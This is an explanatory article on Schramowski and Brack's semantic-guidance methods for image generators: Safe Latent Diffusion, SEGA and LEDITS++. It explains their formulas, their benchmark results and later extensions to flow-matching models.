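# Patrick Schramowski's work on semantic guidance for image generators: SEGA and LEDITS++

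## How Safe Latent Diffusion steers an image generator away from harmful content (2022)

Semantic guidance is a technique for controlling text-to-image models, which turn written descriptions into pictures. The user names a concept in ordinary words, and the technique pushes the picture toward or away from that concept as it forms. The model needs no retraining. Researchers around the Technical University of Darmstadt and the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) developed the idea in three papers. Safe Latent Diffusion (2022) suppresses violent, sexual and otherwise offensive content. SEGA (2023) handles any concept a user can name, and LEDITS++ (2024) applies the method to existing photographs. Patrick Schramowski and Manuel Brack were joint first authors of the first paper. Brack, a doctoral student whom Schramowski supervised, led the other two, and Schramowski co-authored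 them.

In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023) set out to steer Stable Diffusion, an image generator released openly in 2022, away from harmful content. The paper circulated as a preprint from November 2022 and appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR the next year. Stable Diffusion had learned from LAION-2B-en, a set of 2.32 billion images with English captions scraped from the web. It is part of LAION-5B, a larger set that Schramowski had helped to build. The LAION team had labelled the images it suspected of being offensive but left them in, partly so that researchers could study them, and Stable Diffusion's developers trained on them.

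As a result, the model produced nudity and violence even for people who had not asked for either. In a joint interview with Schramowski in Computer Vision News (2023), Brack said that more than 80% of the images generated from a prompt about "the four horsewomen of the apocalypse" showed nudity, for no clear reason. Stable Diffusion came with a classifier that checks the finished picture and replaces it with a black one if it detects nudity. The user then has to try again, often without knowing what went wrong, and a website can switch the filter off. Schramowski and Brack wanted the model to return a picture close to the one the user had requested, without the offending part.

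### How a diffusion model follows a prompt

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, a neural network that developers train by adding random noise to captioned pictures and adjusting the network until it can predict the noise they added. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, uses the network to predict the noise, subtracts a small part of that prediction and repeats, typically about 50 times, until a clean image remains. Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end. The prediction at each step, called the noise estimate, is a grid of many thousands of numbers, one for each value in the latent. Safe Latent Diffusion and its successors change those numbers before the subtraction.

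The prompt acts through the noise estimate too. Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans described what became the standard method in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). Training leaves out the caption for a random share of the pictures, so that a single network can predict noise both with a text and without one. At every step of generation the program then computes two estimates: ε₀, the unconditioned one, for which the text is empty, and εₚ, the one for the prompt. It combines them as follows:

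ε = ε₀ + g · (εₚ − ε₀)

The term in brackets is the difference the prompt makes to the network's estimate, and the guidance scale g multiplies it. At g = 1, the formula gives the network's estimate with the prompt. At g = 7.5, a common default, the image follows the prompt much more closely.

Users soon found a way to turn the same formula against things they did not want. In negative prompting, the program replaces the unconditioned estimate with εₛ, the estimate for a text that describes the unwanted content:

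ε = εₛ + g · (εₚ − εₛ)

With a negative prompt, generation moves toward the main prompt and away from the negative one. This is the obvious way to keep a model from producing violence or nudity, and it requires no extra computation. But it acts on every value at every step, so it often produces a different picture. It also takes up the negative prompt, which artists use for their own purposes.

### The third noise estimate

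Safe Latent Diffusion keeps both ordinary estimates and adds a third, based on a list of twenty terms modelled on the content policies of commercial generators, among them "hate", "suicide", "nudity", "drug use", "weapons" and "cruelty". Every prompt gets the same list, although an operator can add or delete terms. Combining so many harms in one list has a drawback. *When Safety Collides* (2026) computed a separate safety direction for each category of harm and found the directions inconsistent with one another.

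With εₛ now standing for the estimate on this list, the full formula is

ε = ε₀ + g · (εₚ − ε₀ − γ), where γ = μ · (εₛ − ε₀)

The difference εₛ − ε₀ is the concept direction, the change that the unsafe text would make to the unconditioned estimate. Subtracting it moves the image away from the unsafe concept. Because γ is inside the bracket, the guidance scale g multiplies it along with the prompt's contribution. The method requires a third run of the network at each step, in practice a batch of three instead of two. The user can still supply a negative prompt, since the safety list has its own estimate.

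In the Computer Vision News interview, Brack explained the idea as drawing a circle around the unsafe concept on a flat map and keeping the path of generation out of it. Schramowski described computing an error relative to the unsafe point and moving along "this gradient". He used the term loosely, since the method calculates only differences between noise estimates, not a gradient in the sense of neural-network training.

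What separates the method from a plain subtraction is the factor μ, which the program works out afresh for each value in the grid. It first compares the prompt's estimate with the unsafe one. Where εₚ − εₛ is at or above a threshold λ, μ is zero and the value stays as the prompt would have it. Where the difference lies below λ, the program takes

φ = k · (εₚ − εₛ)

with k a safety guidance scale in the hundreds or thousands, and bases μ on the size of φ. The intention is to correct only those values through which the prompt would lead toward the unsafe concept. The comparison is signed, so a value where the prompt's estimate lies well above the unsafe one gets no correction, while a value equally far below gets the full one. Schramowski and colleagues give an intuition for this rule and no derivation. SEGA later replaced it with a simpler one.

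The printed formula contains an error. It sets the factor μ to max(1, |φ|), which would make 1 its minimum and give it no maximum. The correct expression is min(1, |φ|). According to the accompanying explanation, the authors clip the factor to avoid damaging the image, and a larger k only raises the number of values that reach 1. MindSpore Lab's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, a port of the released software to another machine-learning framework, also caps the factor at 1 after multiplying the absolute difference by the scale.

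The two readings lead to very different methods. With k = 1,000 and a value for which εₚ − εₛ is −0.05, the printed formula would multiply the concept direction by 50, while the working code multiplies it by 1. With the cap in place, any difference more than 0.001 below zero gets the maximum, so for most purposes μ acts as an on-off switch. The threshold determines where μ is on, which makes it the most important parameter, and the authors describe it that way.

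### Warm-up, momentum and the four settings

The first steps of generation fix a picture's layout, and the later ones fill in its details. Safe Latent Diffusion applies no safety guidance during a warm-up of several steps, so that the layout can form as it would have without guidance. The drawback is that something offensive may already occupy a large part of the picture when guidance begins.

Momentum compensates for this. The program keeps a running average ν of earlier corrections and adds a share of it to each new one:

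γₜ = μ · (εₛ − ε₀) + m · νₜ

νₜ₊₁ = β · νₜ + (1 − β) · γₜ

The average builds up during the warm-up, even though γ has no effect on the picture yet. Values that need the same correction step after step then get a growing push. If the underlying correction stayed constant, the total would approach 1/(1 − m) times that correction, which is about 1.4 times for m = 0.3 and double for m = 0.5. Safe Latent Diffusion reports visible damage to the images when m is above 0.5.

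Since a professional artist and a four-year-old need different limits, Schramowski and colleagues proposed four settings:

| Setting | Warm-up steps | Scale k | Threshold λ | Momentum scale m | Momentum decay β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0.0 | 0.0 | none |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

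The Weak setting usually removes superficial blood splatters but leaves serious injuries, and it may leave nudity in an oil painting. On nude images, Medium tends to produce something like a bikini, while Strong and Max produce progressively more clothing. Medium became the default when Hugging Face included the method in Diffusers, its library for running image generators. Hugging Face's documentation page, *Safe Stable Diffusion*, now marks the pipeline as deprecated, which means people can still use it but the company no longer tests it or accepts changes.

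The Max setting often alters a picture about as much as negative prompting does, because the two formulas become nearly the same. With a threshold of 1.0 and a scale of 5,000, μ is close to 1 almost everywhere. Leaving momentum aside, the unconditioned estimates inside the bracket then cancel, leaving ε₀ + g · (εₚ − εₛ). Negative prompting gives εₛ + g · (εₚ − εₛ), which differs only in starting from the unsafe estimate εₛ instead of the unconditioned estimate ε₀. The fine control that distinguishes Safe Latent Diffusion therefore exists mainly in the three milder settings. At Max, its remaining advantages are the neutral starting point and the extra push from momentum.

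### A benchmark of real prompts

To measure the effect, the authors needed prompts that lead to offensive images. They first tried RealToxicityPrompts, a collection made for testing language models, but its sentences do not describe scenes, and Stable Diffusion mostly turned them into pictures of jumbled letters. They then used Lexica, a searchable archive of images made with Stable Diffusion and the prompts that produced them. They chose 26 search terms covering seven categories (hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity) and collected the prompts of the top 250 images for each term. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts, which they published as Inappropriate Image Prompts, or I2P.

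Lexica matches search terms to the content of images, not the wording of their prompts, so the prompts often look innocent. The Perspective API, which automatically scores offensive language, rated only 1.5% of them as toxic, and a prompt's toxicity was only weakly related to how often it produced an inappropriate image. A filter that blocks bad words would therefore miss most of the prompts that produce such images. Because of how the prompts were selected, I2P shows how a model behaves on prompts already linked to inappropriate images, but does not estimate how often an ordinary user would see such images.

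An image counted as inappropriate if either of two classifiers flagged it. Q16, from earlier work by Schramowski and others, covers offensive content in general. People in the United States rated its training images on a five-point scale from immoral to moral, and Q16 flags images like those that averaged below 2.5. The training images include almost no explicit nudity, and Q16 performs poorly on it, so the authors added NudeNet, a nudity detector. They used it to flag only exposed genitalia, not other provocative content.

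### What the guidance removed, and what it cost

The team generated ten images for each I2P prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The classifiers flagged 39% of the images generated without guidance, ranging from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images. The table lists the overall share alongside two measures of how guidance affects ordinary images.

| Method | I2P images flagged | FID (lower is better) | Quality judged equal or better | Match to prompt judged equal or better |
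|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 39% | 14.43 | – | – |
| Negative prompting | 18% | – | – | – |
| Weak | 29% | 15.81 | 63.7% | 60.9% |
| Medium | 19% | 16.90 | 62.4% | 59.5% |
| Strong | 13% | 18.28 | 63.1% | 59.6% |
| Max | 9% | 18.76 | 63.6% | 60.6% |

Negative prompting reduces flagged images about as well as Safe Latent Diffusion's Medium setting. The argument that Safe Latent Diffusion is safer than negative prompting therefore depends on its Strong and Max settings, and the argument that it is gentler depends on the milder ones. Max removes more than three quarters of the flagged images. It works best on sexual content and illegal activity, where 6% of images are still flagged, and worst on violence, where 14% are.

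The true share of harmful images at the bottom of that column is hard to know. Q16 errs on the side of flagging images, and Schramowski and colleagues estimate that the classifiers' false positive rate, the share of harmless images they flag by mistake, is roughly equal to the Max results. If that is right and the classifiers miss nothing, the true share falls from about a third without guidance to about 4% at Strong and close to zero at Max. Schramowski and colleagues assume that most of the images flagged at Max are false alarms, but classifiers with a false positive rate of about 9% cannot confirm this.

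The paper also estimates the worst batch of ten images that a user who tries 25 of the I2P prompts should expect to see, and these results are less favorable. Inappropriate images make up 96% of that batch without guidance, 72% at the Strong setting, and 60% at Max. These numbers are certainly too high, because false alarms inflate a maximum more than an average. But they suggest that guidance works poorly on some prompts even where the average looks good.

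The two measures of image quality gave different results. FID, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs, worsened steadily from 14.43 to 18.76 over 30,000 captions as guidance got stronger. Human judges saw no such decline. Crowdworkers compared guided and unguided versions of images from DrawBench, a general set of 200 test prompts, and around 60% of their judgements rated the guided version as good or better. Schramowski and colleagues read this as a slight preference for guided images, but the percentage counts every tie in the method's favour. If a fifth of the judges were indifferent and the rest split evenly, the result would also be 60%. It is therefore good evidence against a large loss of quality but weak evidence for a gain. With stronger settings, some judges did move from indifference to preferring the guided version, which the researchers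 attributed to more cheerful content, such as happy pets.

### Nudity by nationality

The paper's other experiment examines a bias that Stable Diffusion learned from its training data. The researchers gave it the prompt "[country] body" for 50 countries, generated 100 images for each and used NudeNet to count those with explicit nudity. They chose the wording because it is ambiguous; an image search for it might return charts of average body size, or flags. On average, 35% of the images for each country were explicit. Japan had the highest rate, at over 75%, and rates were generally much higher for European, Asian and Oceanic countries than for African and American ones. The training data had the same bias. Of the 100 images in LAION-2B-en closest to "japanese body", about 90% were explicit, compared with an average of 22% across the 50 countries.

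With guidance at Strong, the average fell to 9.25% and Japan's figure to 12%, which removed most of the nudity and most of the gap between Japan and the average. The countries that the model sexualised most without guidance tended to remain the most sexualised with it, though at a much lower level. The figures for each country with and without guidance had a medium-sized, statistically significant correlation (r = 0.52).

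Filtering the training data had a comparable effect in this test. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had removed sexual images from its training set, produced nudity for 12% of the country prompts without guidance and 6% with it. On I2P as a whole, where nudity is only one of seven categories, version 2.0 without guidance did no better than its predecessor. The classifiers flagged 40% of its images, compared with 10% with guidance at the Max setting.

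Schramowski returned to the country experiment when Computer Vision News asked about the method's limits. He said some concepts were hard to avoid, especially the association of Asian women with nudity. The team could avoid it completely only "if we moved strongly away from the text prompt", which meant losing the similarity to the original picture that the milder settings were meant to preserve.

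## How SEGA adds or removes any concept during generation (2023)

Safe Latent Diffusion steers images away from a single concept, defined by a list of unsafe terms. The same arithmetic would work for any other text, and adding the concept direction instead of subtracting it would move the image toward the concept. In December 2022, a month after the Safe Latent Diffusion preprint, *The Stable Artist* (Brack, Schramowski and colleagues, 2022) extended the method in both ways. It lets a user name any number of concepts and strengthen or suppress each one.

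Brack and colleagues had in mind an artist who refines a picture over several attempts. The first picture from a prompt is rarely what the artist wanted, and even a small change to the prompt often produces an entirely different one. Semantic guidance keeps the prompt and the starting noise and applies the requested change as a separate adjustment during generation. In one example, the researchers started with a picture of a car. Adding "carbon emissions" turned it into a much older car, and removing "safety" turned it into a convertible. They suggested that such tests could show what an image generator has learned about abstract concepts.

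The preprint kept most of Safe Latent Diffusion's method, including the signed comparison with the prompt's estimate, scales of up to 5,000 and the misprinted maximum. Its only evidence was example images. Brack, Friedrich and colleagues replaced the formula and added user studies in *SEGA* (2023), short for semantic guidance, which they published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

### The formula

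For each concept i, the network computes one more noise estimate, εᵢ, from the text that names the concept. The program then takes the concept direction and flips its sign if the user wants the concept removed:

ψᵢ = εᵢ − ε₀ to add the concept, or ψᵢ = −(εᵢ − ε₀) to remove it

It keeps only the largest values, whether positive or negative, and multiplies them by the concept's guidance scale sᵢ:

γᵢ = sᵢ · ψᵢ where |ψᵢ| reaches the threshold λᵢ, and 0 everywhere else

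The threshold is a percentile, so λᵢ = 0.95 keeps the top 5% of values. Finally, the program adds the results for all concepts, each with a weight wᵢ, to the ordinary estimate:

ε = ε₀ + g · (εₚ − ε₀) + Σ wᵢ · γᵢ

Warm-up sets a concept's weight to zero for the first steps. Momentum is still available, but Brack and colleagues found that most edits turn out well without it.

The concept terms are now outside the bracket, so the prompt's guidance scale g no longer multiplies them. This makes the settings easier to understand. A concept scale of 3 or 4 is enough for a subtle change, and the scale can often go above 20 without visibly damaging the image.

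The new rule also selects values differently. Safe Latent Diffusion compares the unsafe estimate with the prompt's estimate, so in principle it can leave a harmless picture unchanged. SEGA applies a percentile threshold to the concept direction alone, which always selects the same share of values. If a user asks it to remove hats from a picture without hats, it still changes 5% of the values at every step.

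Brack and colleagues connect the formula to an older technique that steers generation with a separate image classifier. If the noise estimates were exact, the concept direction would be proportional to the gradient of the log-probability that the noisy image shows the concept, so following it would make the concept more likely. But the network that produces the estimates is not constrained to behave like such a gradient. The authors concede that the derivation therefore guarantees nothing, so the evidence for SEGA has to come from experiments.

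### King − male + female

The best-known example of the method adapts a calculation from language research. Word2vec, a 2013 program that represents words as lists of numbers, placed "king − male + female" close to "queen". *The Stable Artist* and *SEGA* both repeat the calculation with images. Starting from the prompt "a portrait of a king", the program removes the concept "male" and adds "female", which produces a portrait of a queen with a similar composition.

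Both papers illustrate this with a flat map, meant only as an aid to intuition, on which the regions "royal" and "male" overlap. The prompt leads into that overlap, and the two concept directions shift the destination to where "royal" overlaps with "female". In 2022 the researchers thought the example might mean that the model stores concepts separately to some extent. A year later they concluded only that a user can have this kind of control whether or not the model separates its concepts.

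### Why a few values are enough

When Brack and colleagues plotted the values of a concept direction, they found a bell curve, with most values near zero and a few far out on either side. They found by trial that the outermost 1 to 5% are enough for most edits. Style changes affect the whole picture and typically need 10 to 20%. The example code in *Semantic Guidance*, Hugging Face's documentation of the public version, uses 1% of the values for a smile, 2.5% for glasses, 4% for a beard and 7.5% for curls.

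The selected values tend to lie where the change belongs. For a portrait to which SEGA added glasses, the researchers marked the values above the threshold at successive steps, and the marks clustered around the eyes. The threshold thus creates an implicit mask that the user doesn't have to draw. However, an edit can affect a larger share of the image than the percentage of values selected. Stable Diffusion's latent holds four values for each location, so 5% of the values could touch up to 20% of the locations. The paper illustrates different thresholds only with sample pictures and gives no success rates for them.

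An example with five values instead of thousands shows what the threshold does. The user wants to remove a concept. The unconditioned estimate is zero, the prompt scale is 7.5, the concept scale is 5, and the threshold is 0.8, which keeps one value in five.

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 | Value 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt direction | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Concept direction | 0.05 | −0.40 | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.03 |
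| Result with the prompt alone | 1.5 | −0.75 | 2.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Result with SEGA | 1.5 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Result with negative prompting | 1.175 | 1.85 | 2.12 | −0.65 | 0.945 |

Only the second value of the concept direction passes the threshold. SEGA flips its sign and multiplies it by 5, which gives +2.0, so the second value of the result rises from −0.75 to 1.25. The other four values stay unchanged. Negative prompting computes 7.5 times the prompt direction minus 6.5 times the concept direction, which changes all five values. The strength of the removal also depends on the prompt's scale, so a user cannot weaken the removal without weakening the prompt. Several unwanted concepts have to share one negative prompt, and in Brack and colleagues' examples one of them sometimes remained.

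### Four claimed properties

The researchers claim that SEGA's directions are robust, unique, monotonic and isolated. They use "robust" to mean that a single word works without a description of how the concept should look. For example, guidance toward "glasses" put suitable glasses on faces in several kinds of image. As evidence, they show a row of successful examples, but they do not report how many attempts failed.

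The researchers claim that one can compute a direction once and reuse it, a property they confusingly call "unique". They stored the direction for "glasses" from one portrait and added it while generating others, and the new faces wore glasses, even in a drawing. But this works only if the new image starts from the same random noise and has a similar composition. In a test with six images, the stored direction added glasses to three and had no effect on the other three. Hugging Face's version accepts stored directions, one for each generation step, but calculating a new direction is safer for most purposes.

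Monotonic means that a larger scale produces more of the concept. One series of faces goes from a frown to a broad smile as the scale rises, and a grid of street scenes loses its trees along one axis and its crowd along the other. The formula guarantees this only within a single step, where doubling the scale doubles the push toward or away from the concept. After that, the network computes new estimates from a different latent, so the effect on the finished picture has to be tested. The researchers did not measure it beyond these examples.

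SEGA claims that several edits do not disturb one another, a property called isolation, because each uses so few values. Edits to the same part of the face, such as a smile and a beard, can overlap more than edits that use values at random. Two edits that each used a random 5% of the values would share only one in twenty of those. An edit at one step also changes what the network receives at the next. Isolation therefore needs testing, and it is the only one of the four properties for which the paper gives success rates.

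Each added concept also slows generation. Brack and colleagues' implementation runs the network once more per concept at every step, although they describe SEGA as working "within a single forward pass". With four concepts, it computes six noise estimates per step instead of two, or 300 instead of 100 for a picture generated in 50 steps.

### The face study

For their main experiment, the researchers generated 250 portraits with Stable Diffusion from the prompt "an image of the face of a random person" and edited ten attributes. They first tried to score the results with a classifier trained on photographs of celebrities. It was over 95% accurate on such photographs but below 20% on some attributes of the generated faces, so they hired crowdworkers. Three of them answered a question about each image, such as whether the person was wearing glasses. An edit counted as a success if the majority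 saw the intended change.

SEGA added the attribute in 95.0% of cases and removed it in 92.1%. It always succeeded in changing gender and adding glasses. It added baldness in only 82.1% of cases, because long hair takes up much of a portrait and the chosen settings were too weak to replace it. The success rate for bangs was 82.7%, and the researchers suspect that many annotators did not know the word. The removal figures come from fewer images, since a face must have an attribute before SEGA can remove it. Only six of the original faces had glasses, and 18 were bald. When SEGA failed to remove a beard or gray hair, it had usually reduced it.

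Two further tests applied four edits at once. The first added glasses, a smile, curls and a beard, and all four appeared together in 90.7% of 55 images. The second removed a smile, added makeup and a hat, and made the person female, and all four edits succeeded in 75.6% of 45 images. Brack and colleagues conclude that the edits do not interfere, since each attribute succeeds about as often in combination as alone. This holds for seven of the eight attributes, but the success rate for hats fell from 99.0% alone to 88.6% in combination, which suggests some interference. The authors also point out that the combined rate would be zero if two of the four concepts excluded each other, but a nonzero rate rules out only the most extreme kind of conflict.

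The combined rates are also lower than they should be, given the rates for single attributes. In the first set, smiles failed in 3.6% of images, curls in 1.8%, and glasses and beards never, so at least 94.6% of the images should have shown all four. Most likely, images on which the annotators disagreed about one attribute counted as failures in the combined score. In that case, SEGA's actual success rates are higher than 90.7% and 75.6%.

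The study measured whether the new attribute was present, not whether the rest of the face had stayed the same. The researchers also used FID to compare overall image quality against a collection of real portraits. The score improved from 117.73 before editing to 59.86 after, which they attribute to SEGA removing unnatural details from the faces. FID is unreliable for only 250 images, so the size of the improvement means little.

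### Comparison with other methods

Another user study compared SEGA with three other methods. Composable Diffusion also combines noise estimates for several texts, but without a threshold. Prompt-to-Prompt edits the network's attention maps, which link words to regions of the image, and handles one edit at a time. Disentanglement runs a separate optimization to find a suitable mixture of two text representations. The researchers tuned every method on one set of random seeds and tested it on another.

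| Method | Several edits | Small changes | Style transfer | Object removal | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composable Diffusion | 35.0% | 72.0% | 100.0% | 35.0% | 60.5% |
| Prompt-to-Prompt | 35.0% | 68.0% | 65.0% | 5.0% | 43.3% |
| Disentanglement | 35.0% | 65.4% | 65.0% | 0.0% | 41.4% |
| SEGA | 80.0% | 90.9% | 90.0% | 30.0% | 72.7% |

SEGA's lead comes from multiple edits and small changes, the tasks it was designed for. Most of the percentages are multiples of five, which suggests about 20 images per task. If so, Composable Diffusion beat SEGA by one image in removing objects and by two in style transfer. Composable Diffusion also tended to change more than the user had asked for. Where both methods succeeded, people judged SEGA's picture closer to the original in 83% of pairs and Composable Diffusion's in 13%.

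The low scores for removing objects matter more for safety, the technique's original purpose. As with beards, the methods often reduced the number of objects without removing them all. *The Stable Artist* had already noted that Stable Diffusion tends to cover an unwanted object with new details instead of showing what would be behind it. The comparison does not include negative prompting, which the paper compares with SEGA only through sample pictures.

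### The dispute over noise estimates

SEGA's results contradicted a recent argument. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, had held that noise estimates are the wrong place to edit an image. They considered a common procedure, called DDIM, that uses each noise estimate twice: to predict the clean image, and then to put back a slightly smaller amount of noise. If someone shifts the estimate by Δε, the two uses push in opposite directions, and the latent changes by only

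Δx = (√(1 − αₜ₋₁) − √(1 − αₜ) / √(1 − βₜ)) · Δε

Here βₜ is the amount of noise that training adds at step t, and αₜ measures how much of the original image remains. Because βₜ is tiny, the bracket is close to zero, so Kwon and colleagues concluded that the shifts cancel out.

The calculation is correct, but the conclusion does not follow. The same factor multiplies the network's estimate, so if it made Δε negligible, it would make the whole estimate negligible too, and the model could never turn noise into a picture. Small changes add up over many steps if they keep pointing the same way. Classifier-free guidance shifts the estimate like this at every step, which visibly changes the image. Kwon and colleagues illustrated their theorem with random perturbations, which have no consistent direction.

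Their remedy was to apply the shift only to the predicted clean image. According to *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023), this mainly amplifies an edit, and rescaling the direction gives very similar results.

Kwon and colleagues also had stronger, experimental evidence. Even with their remedy, a shift in the noise estimate that made one face smile distorted other faces. The same kind of shift in the network's bottleneck, its most compressed inner layer, made all the faces smile. They therefore trained a small extra network for each attribute to edit the bottleneck, which took about 20 minutes on three graphics cards.

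Brack and colleagues replied that SEGA refutes the claim that noise estimates are unsuitable for control, since it makes such edits from noise estimates alone, for any concept and without training. It does refute that general claim, but not the finding about reusing directions, because SEGA calculates a new direction for each image at each step. When its directions are stored and reused, they fail if the starting noise changes, much as Kwon and colleagues would have predicted. Kwon and colleagues also used different models, which generated faces, dogs, churches or bedrooms and took no text prompt, so there was no text from which to compute a concept direction.

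### Transfer to flow-matching models

Brack and colleagues expected SEGA to work with any model that uses classifier-free guidance and showed examples from two other generators, Paella and DeepFloyd-IF. Many newer generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, use flow matching. Training mixes an image x₀ with noise x₁ along a straight line, xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁, and the network learns to predict the velocity v = x₁ − x₀ instead of the noise.

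In theory, the change makes little difference. A predicted velocity v implies a noise estimate of xₜ + (1 − t) · v, so the noise estimates for two texts at the same point differ by 1 − t times the difference between their velocities. This factor is the same for every value in the grid, so SEGA's percentile would select the same values either way. Only the strength of the push at different steps would need adjusting.

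The closest practical test is *Reflection-Guided Dynamics Rectification for Text-to-Image Generation* (Xu, Ying and colleagues, October 2026), which cites SEGA as a basis for its method of correcting mistakes in finished pictures. If a picture shows three chimneys instead of two, the program computes one velocity for a text describing the correct state and another for a text describing the mistake. It then generates the picture again from the same noise, adding the difference between the two velocities at every step. It limits this addition to a fraction of the ordinary velocity rather than using a percentile threshold.

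On three text-to-image models and one image editor, this raised scores on a 100-point checklist by 3.7 to 4.4 points. The best alternative for each model gained 2.2 to 3.4 points with the same number of extra images. The method tries several strengths and keeps the best picture, so even a useless direction should gain something by luck. Xu and colleagues tested random directions, which gained 1.3 points on average, compared with 4.3 for the correct ones. The meaning of the direction therefore accounts for most of the improvement. The method repaired only 13 to 24% of the remaining errors, and the same AI model both scored the pictures and provided the feedback for correcting them.

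Work on a video and image model supports SEGA's use of warm-up and local masks. In *ConceptWeaver*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured how much a single word in the prompt changes the velocity. For "glasses", the signal was weak and spread out at first, strong and confined to the right place midway through generation, and reduced to scattered fine noise by the end. A percentile threshold would keep selecting values during that last phase, when they have little to do with glasses. An optional setting in Hugging Face's version of SEGA would avoid this by switching a concept off after a given step. *ConceptWeaver* adds up concept directions much as SEGA does, but learns them from a reference picture.

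A direction may be easier to reuse if it comes from many images. *Flow-Direct* (2026) builds its guidance from two sets of 64 pictures, such as ordinary puppies and cartoon puppies. The guidance for "sketch" and "cartoon" could be added together, and guidance made from puppies also worked on cats.

*Coupled Guidance for Flow Matching* (Clémente, Brunswic and colleagues, 2026) shows that a guidance method copied directly from diffusion models can push a flow-matching model to points it was not trained on, where its predictions become unreliable. In a robot task with an obstacle, the direct copy succeeded 36% of the time and the corrected version up to 81%. The experiments covered robot control and the restoration of damaged images, using guidance from outside the model, so the figures do not apply directly to concepts named in words. But a large concept scale could also push a model to points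 it was not trained on, and the range of scales that was safe for Stable Diffusion 1.5 may not be safe for its successors.

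## How LEDITS++ edits existing photographs (2023 to 2024)

SEGA keeps an edited picture close to the original by starting from the same random noise. A photograph from a camera has no starting noise, so LEDITS++ first finds noise values from which the model would reproduce the photograph, a step called inversion. It then repeats the generation from those values and applies the guidance as it does so.

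The crudest method, SDEdit, skips inversion. It adds noise to the photograph and lets the model remove it again, but the noise hides much of the original and the model fills the gaps with its own details. Most researchers instead ran the DDIM procedure backwards. DDIM adds no randomness during generation, so a program can in principle retrace the path from the finished picture to its starting noise, but this is exact only for infinitely small steps. Larger steps introduce small errors that accumulate, and they get much worse with classifier-free guidance, which editing needs. Some methods correct the errors with a separate optimization for each photograph, which is slow.

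In 2023, Huberman-Spiegelglas, Kulikov and Michaeli introduced a better method, edit-friendly DDPM inversion. It uses DDPM, a generation procedure that adds a little fresh noise after each step. This noise is normally random, but a program can choose it so that generation reproduces the photograph.

### LEDITS

In July 2023, Tsaban and Passos, both at Hugging Face, combined this inversion with SEGA in *LEDITS* (2023). They tried this in two ways. In one, the prompt stays empty, so the model would return the photograph unchanged without SEGA, and SEGA makes all the changes. In the other, a new prompt describes the desired picture, and SEGA adds or removes further concepts. As in SEGA, the edits in their examples grew gradually stronger as the concept's scale increased. They called the report "casual and exploratory" and left measurements to later work.

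The two groups then worked together on *LEDITS++* (Brack, Friedrich and colleagues, 2023), which replaced the inversion with a faster one and gave each edit its own mask. Schramowski, Tsaban and Passos were among the co-authors, and the paper appeared at CVPR in 2024.

### Inversion with a faster solver

LEDITS++ begins by making a noisy copy of the photograph for every step t of the generation:

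xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε̃ₜ

Here x₀ is the photograph's latent, αₜ measures how much of it remains, and ε̃ₜ is random noise. The program draws independent noise for each copy, whereas ordinary noising builds each copy from the one before. Neighboring copies therefore differ more, and the values that connect them contain more of the photograph's structure, which helps preserve it during an edit.

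The program then calculates those connecting values. A generation step has the form

xₜ₋₁ = μₜ + σₜ · zₜ

where μₜ is the mean that the program predicts for the next image from the network's noise estimates, σₜ is the amount of fresh noise, and zₜ is normally random. During inversion, the program already knows the next image, so it can solve for zₜ and store the result:

zₜ = (xₜ₋₁ − μₜ) / σₜ

Suppose the predicted mean for one value is 1.1, the actual next value is 1.4, and σ is 0.2. The stored residual is then (1.4 − 1.1) / 0.2 = 1.5. Replaying the step without an edit gives 1.1 + 0.2 · 1.5 = 1.4, the original value. If an edit moves the mean to 1.3, the same residual gives 1.3 + 0.2 · 1.5 = 1.6. The edit raises the result by 0.2, and the residual still adds the 0.3 derived from the original photograph.

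Any model can reconstruct the unedited photograph perfectly, because the residual makes up the difference left by the network's prediction. This guarantee does not extend to edited images. Once an edit changes one step, the network receives a different image at the next step and may change other parts of the image too. Repeating the inversion with new noise gives different residuals and the same reconstruction, but a different version of the edit, such as another style of sunglasses.

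The gain in speed comes from a solver called sde-dpm-solver++. DDPM uses only the current noise estimate to predict the next image. The newer solver also uses the previous estimate, which lets it take larger steps. That estimate is already stored, so the solver needs no extra run of the network. Brack and colleagues also found that they could usually skip the noisiest 10 to 20% of the steps without making the edits worse.

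Because the formula divides by σ, this inversion works only with procedures that add noise during generation. Flow-matching models usually add none, so they would need a modified procedure before LEDITS++ could invert a photograph this way.

### A guidance term and a mask for each edit

During the second pass, the program adds one guidance term per edit to the unconditioned estimate:

ε = ε₀ + Σ γᵢ, where γᵢ = sᵢ · Mᵢ¹ · Mᵢ² · ψᵢ

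The concept direction ψᵢ and the scale sᵢ work as in SEGA. Unlike SEGA's formula, this one has no prompt term, because the stored residuals determine what the picture shows. Without any edits, the sum is zero and the output is the original photograph.

M¹ and M² are grids of ones and zeros, and an edit affects only values where both are one. M² comes from SEGA's percentile threshold. It follows outlines closely but can select values in unrelated parts of the picture. M¹ comes from the network's attention maps for the words of the edit. The program averages these maps over the network's layers, adds them over the words and keeps the strongest regions. The maps have only 16 × 16 cells, compared with 64 × 64 in the latent, so M¹ shows roughly where the edit belongs and M² supplies the detail. Both come from the network run that the concept direction already requires, so they take little extra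 computation.

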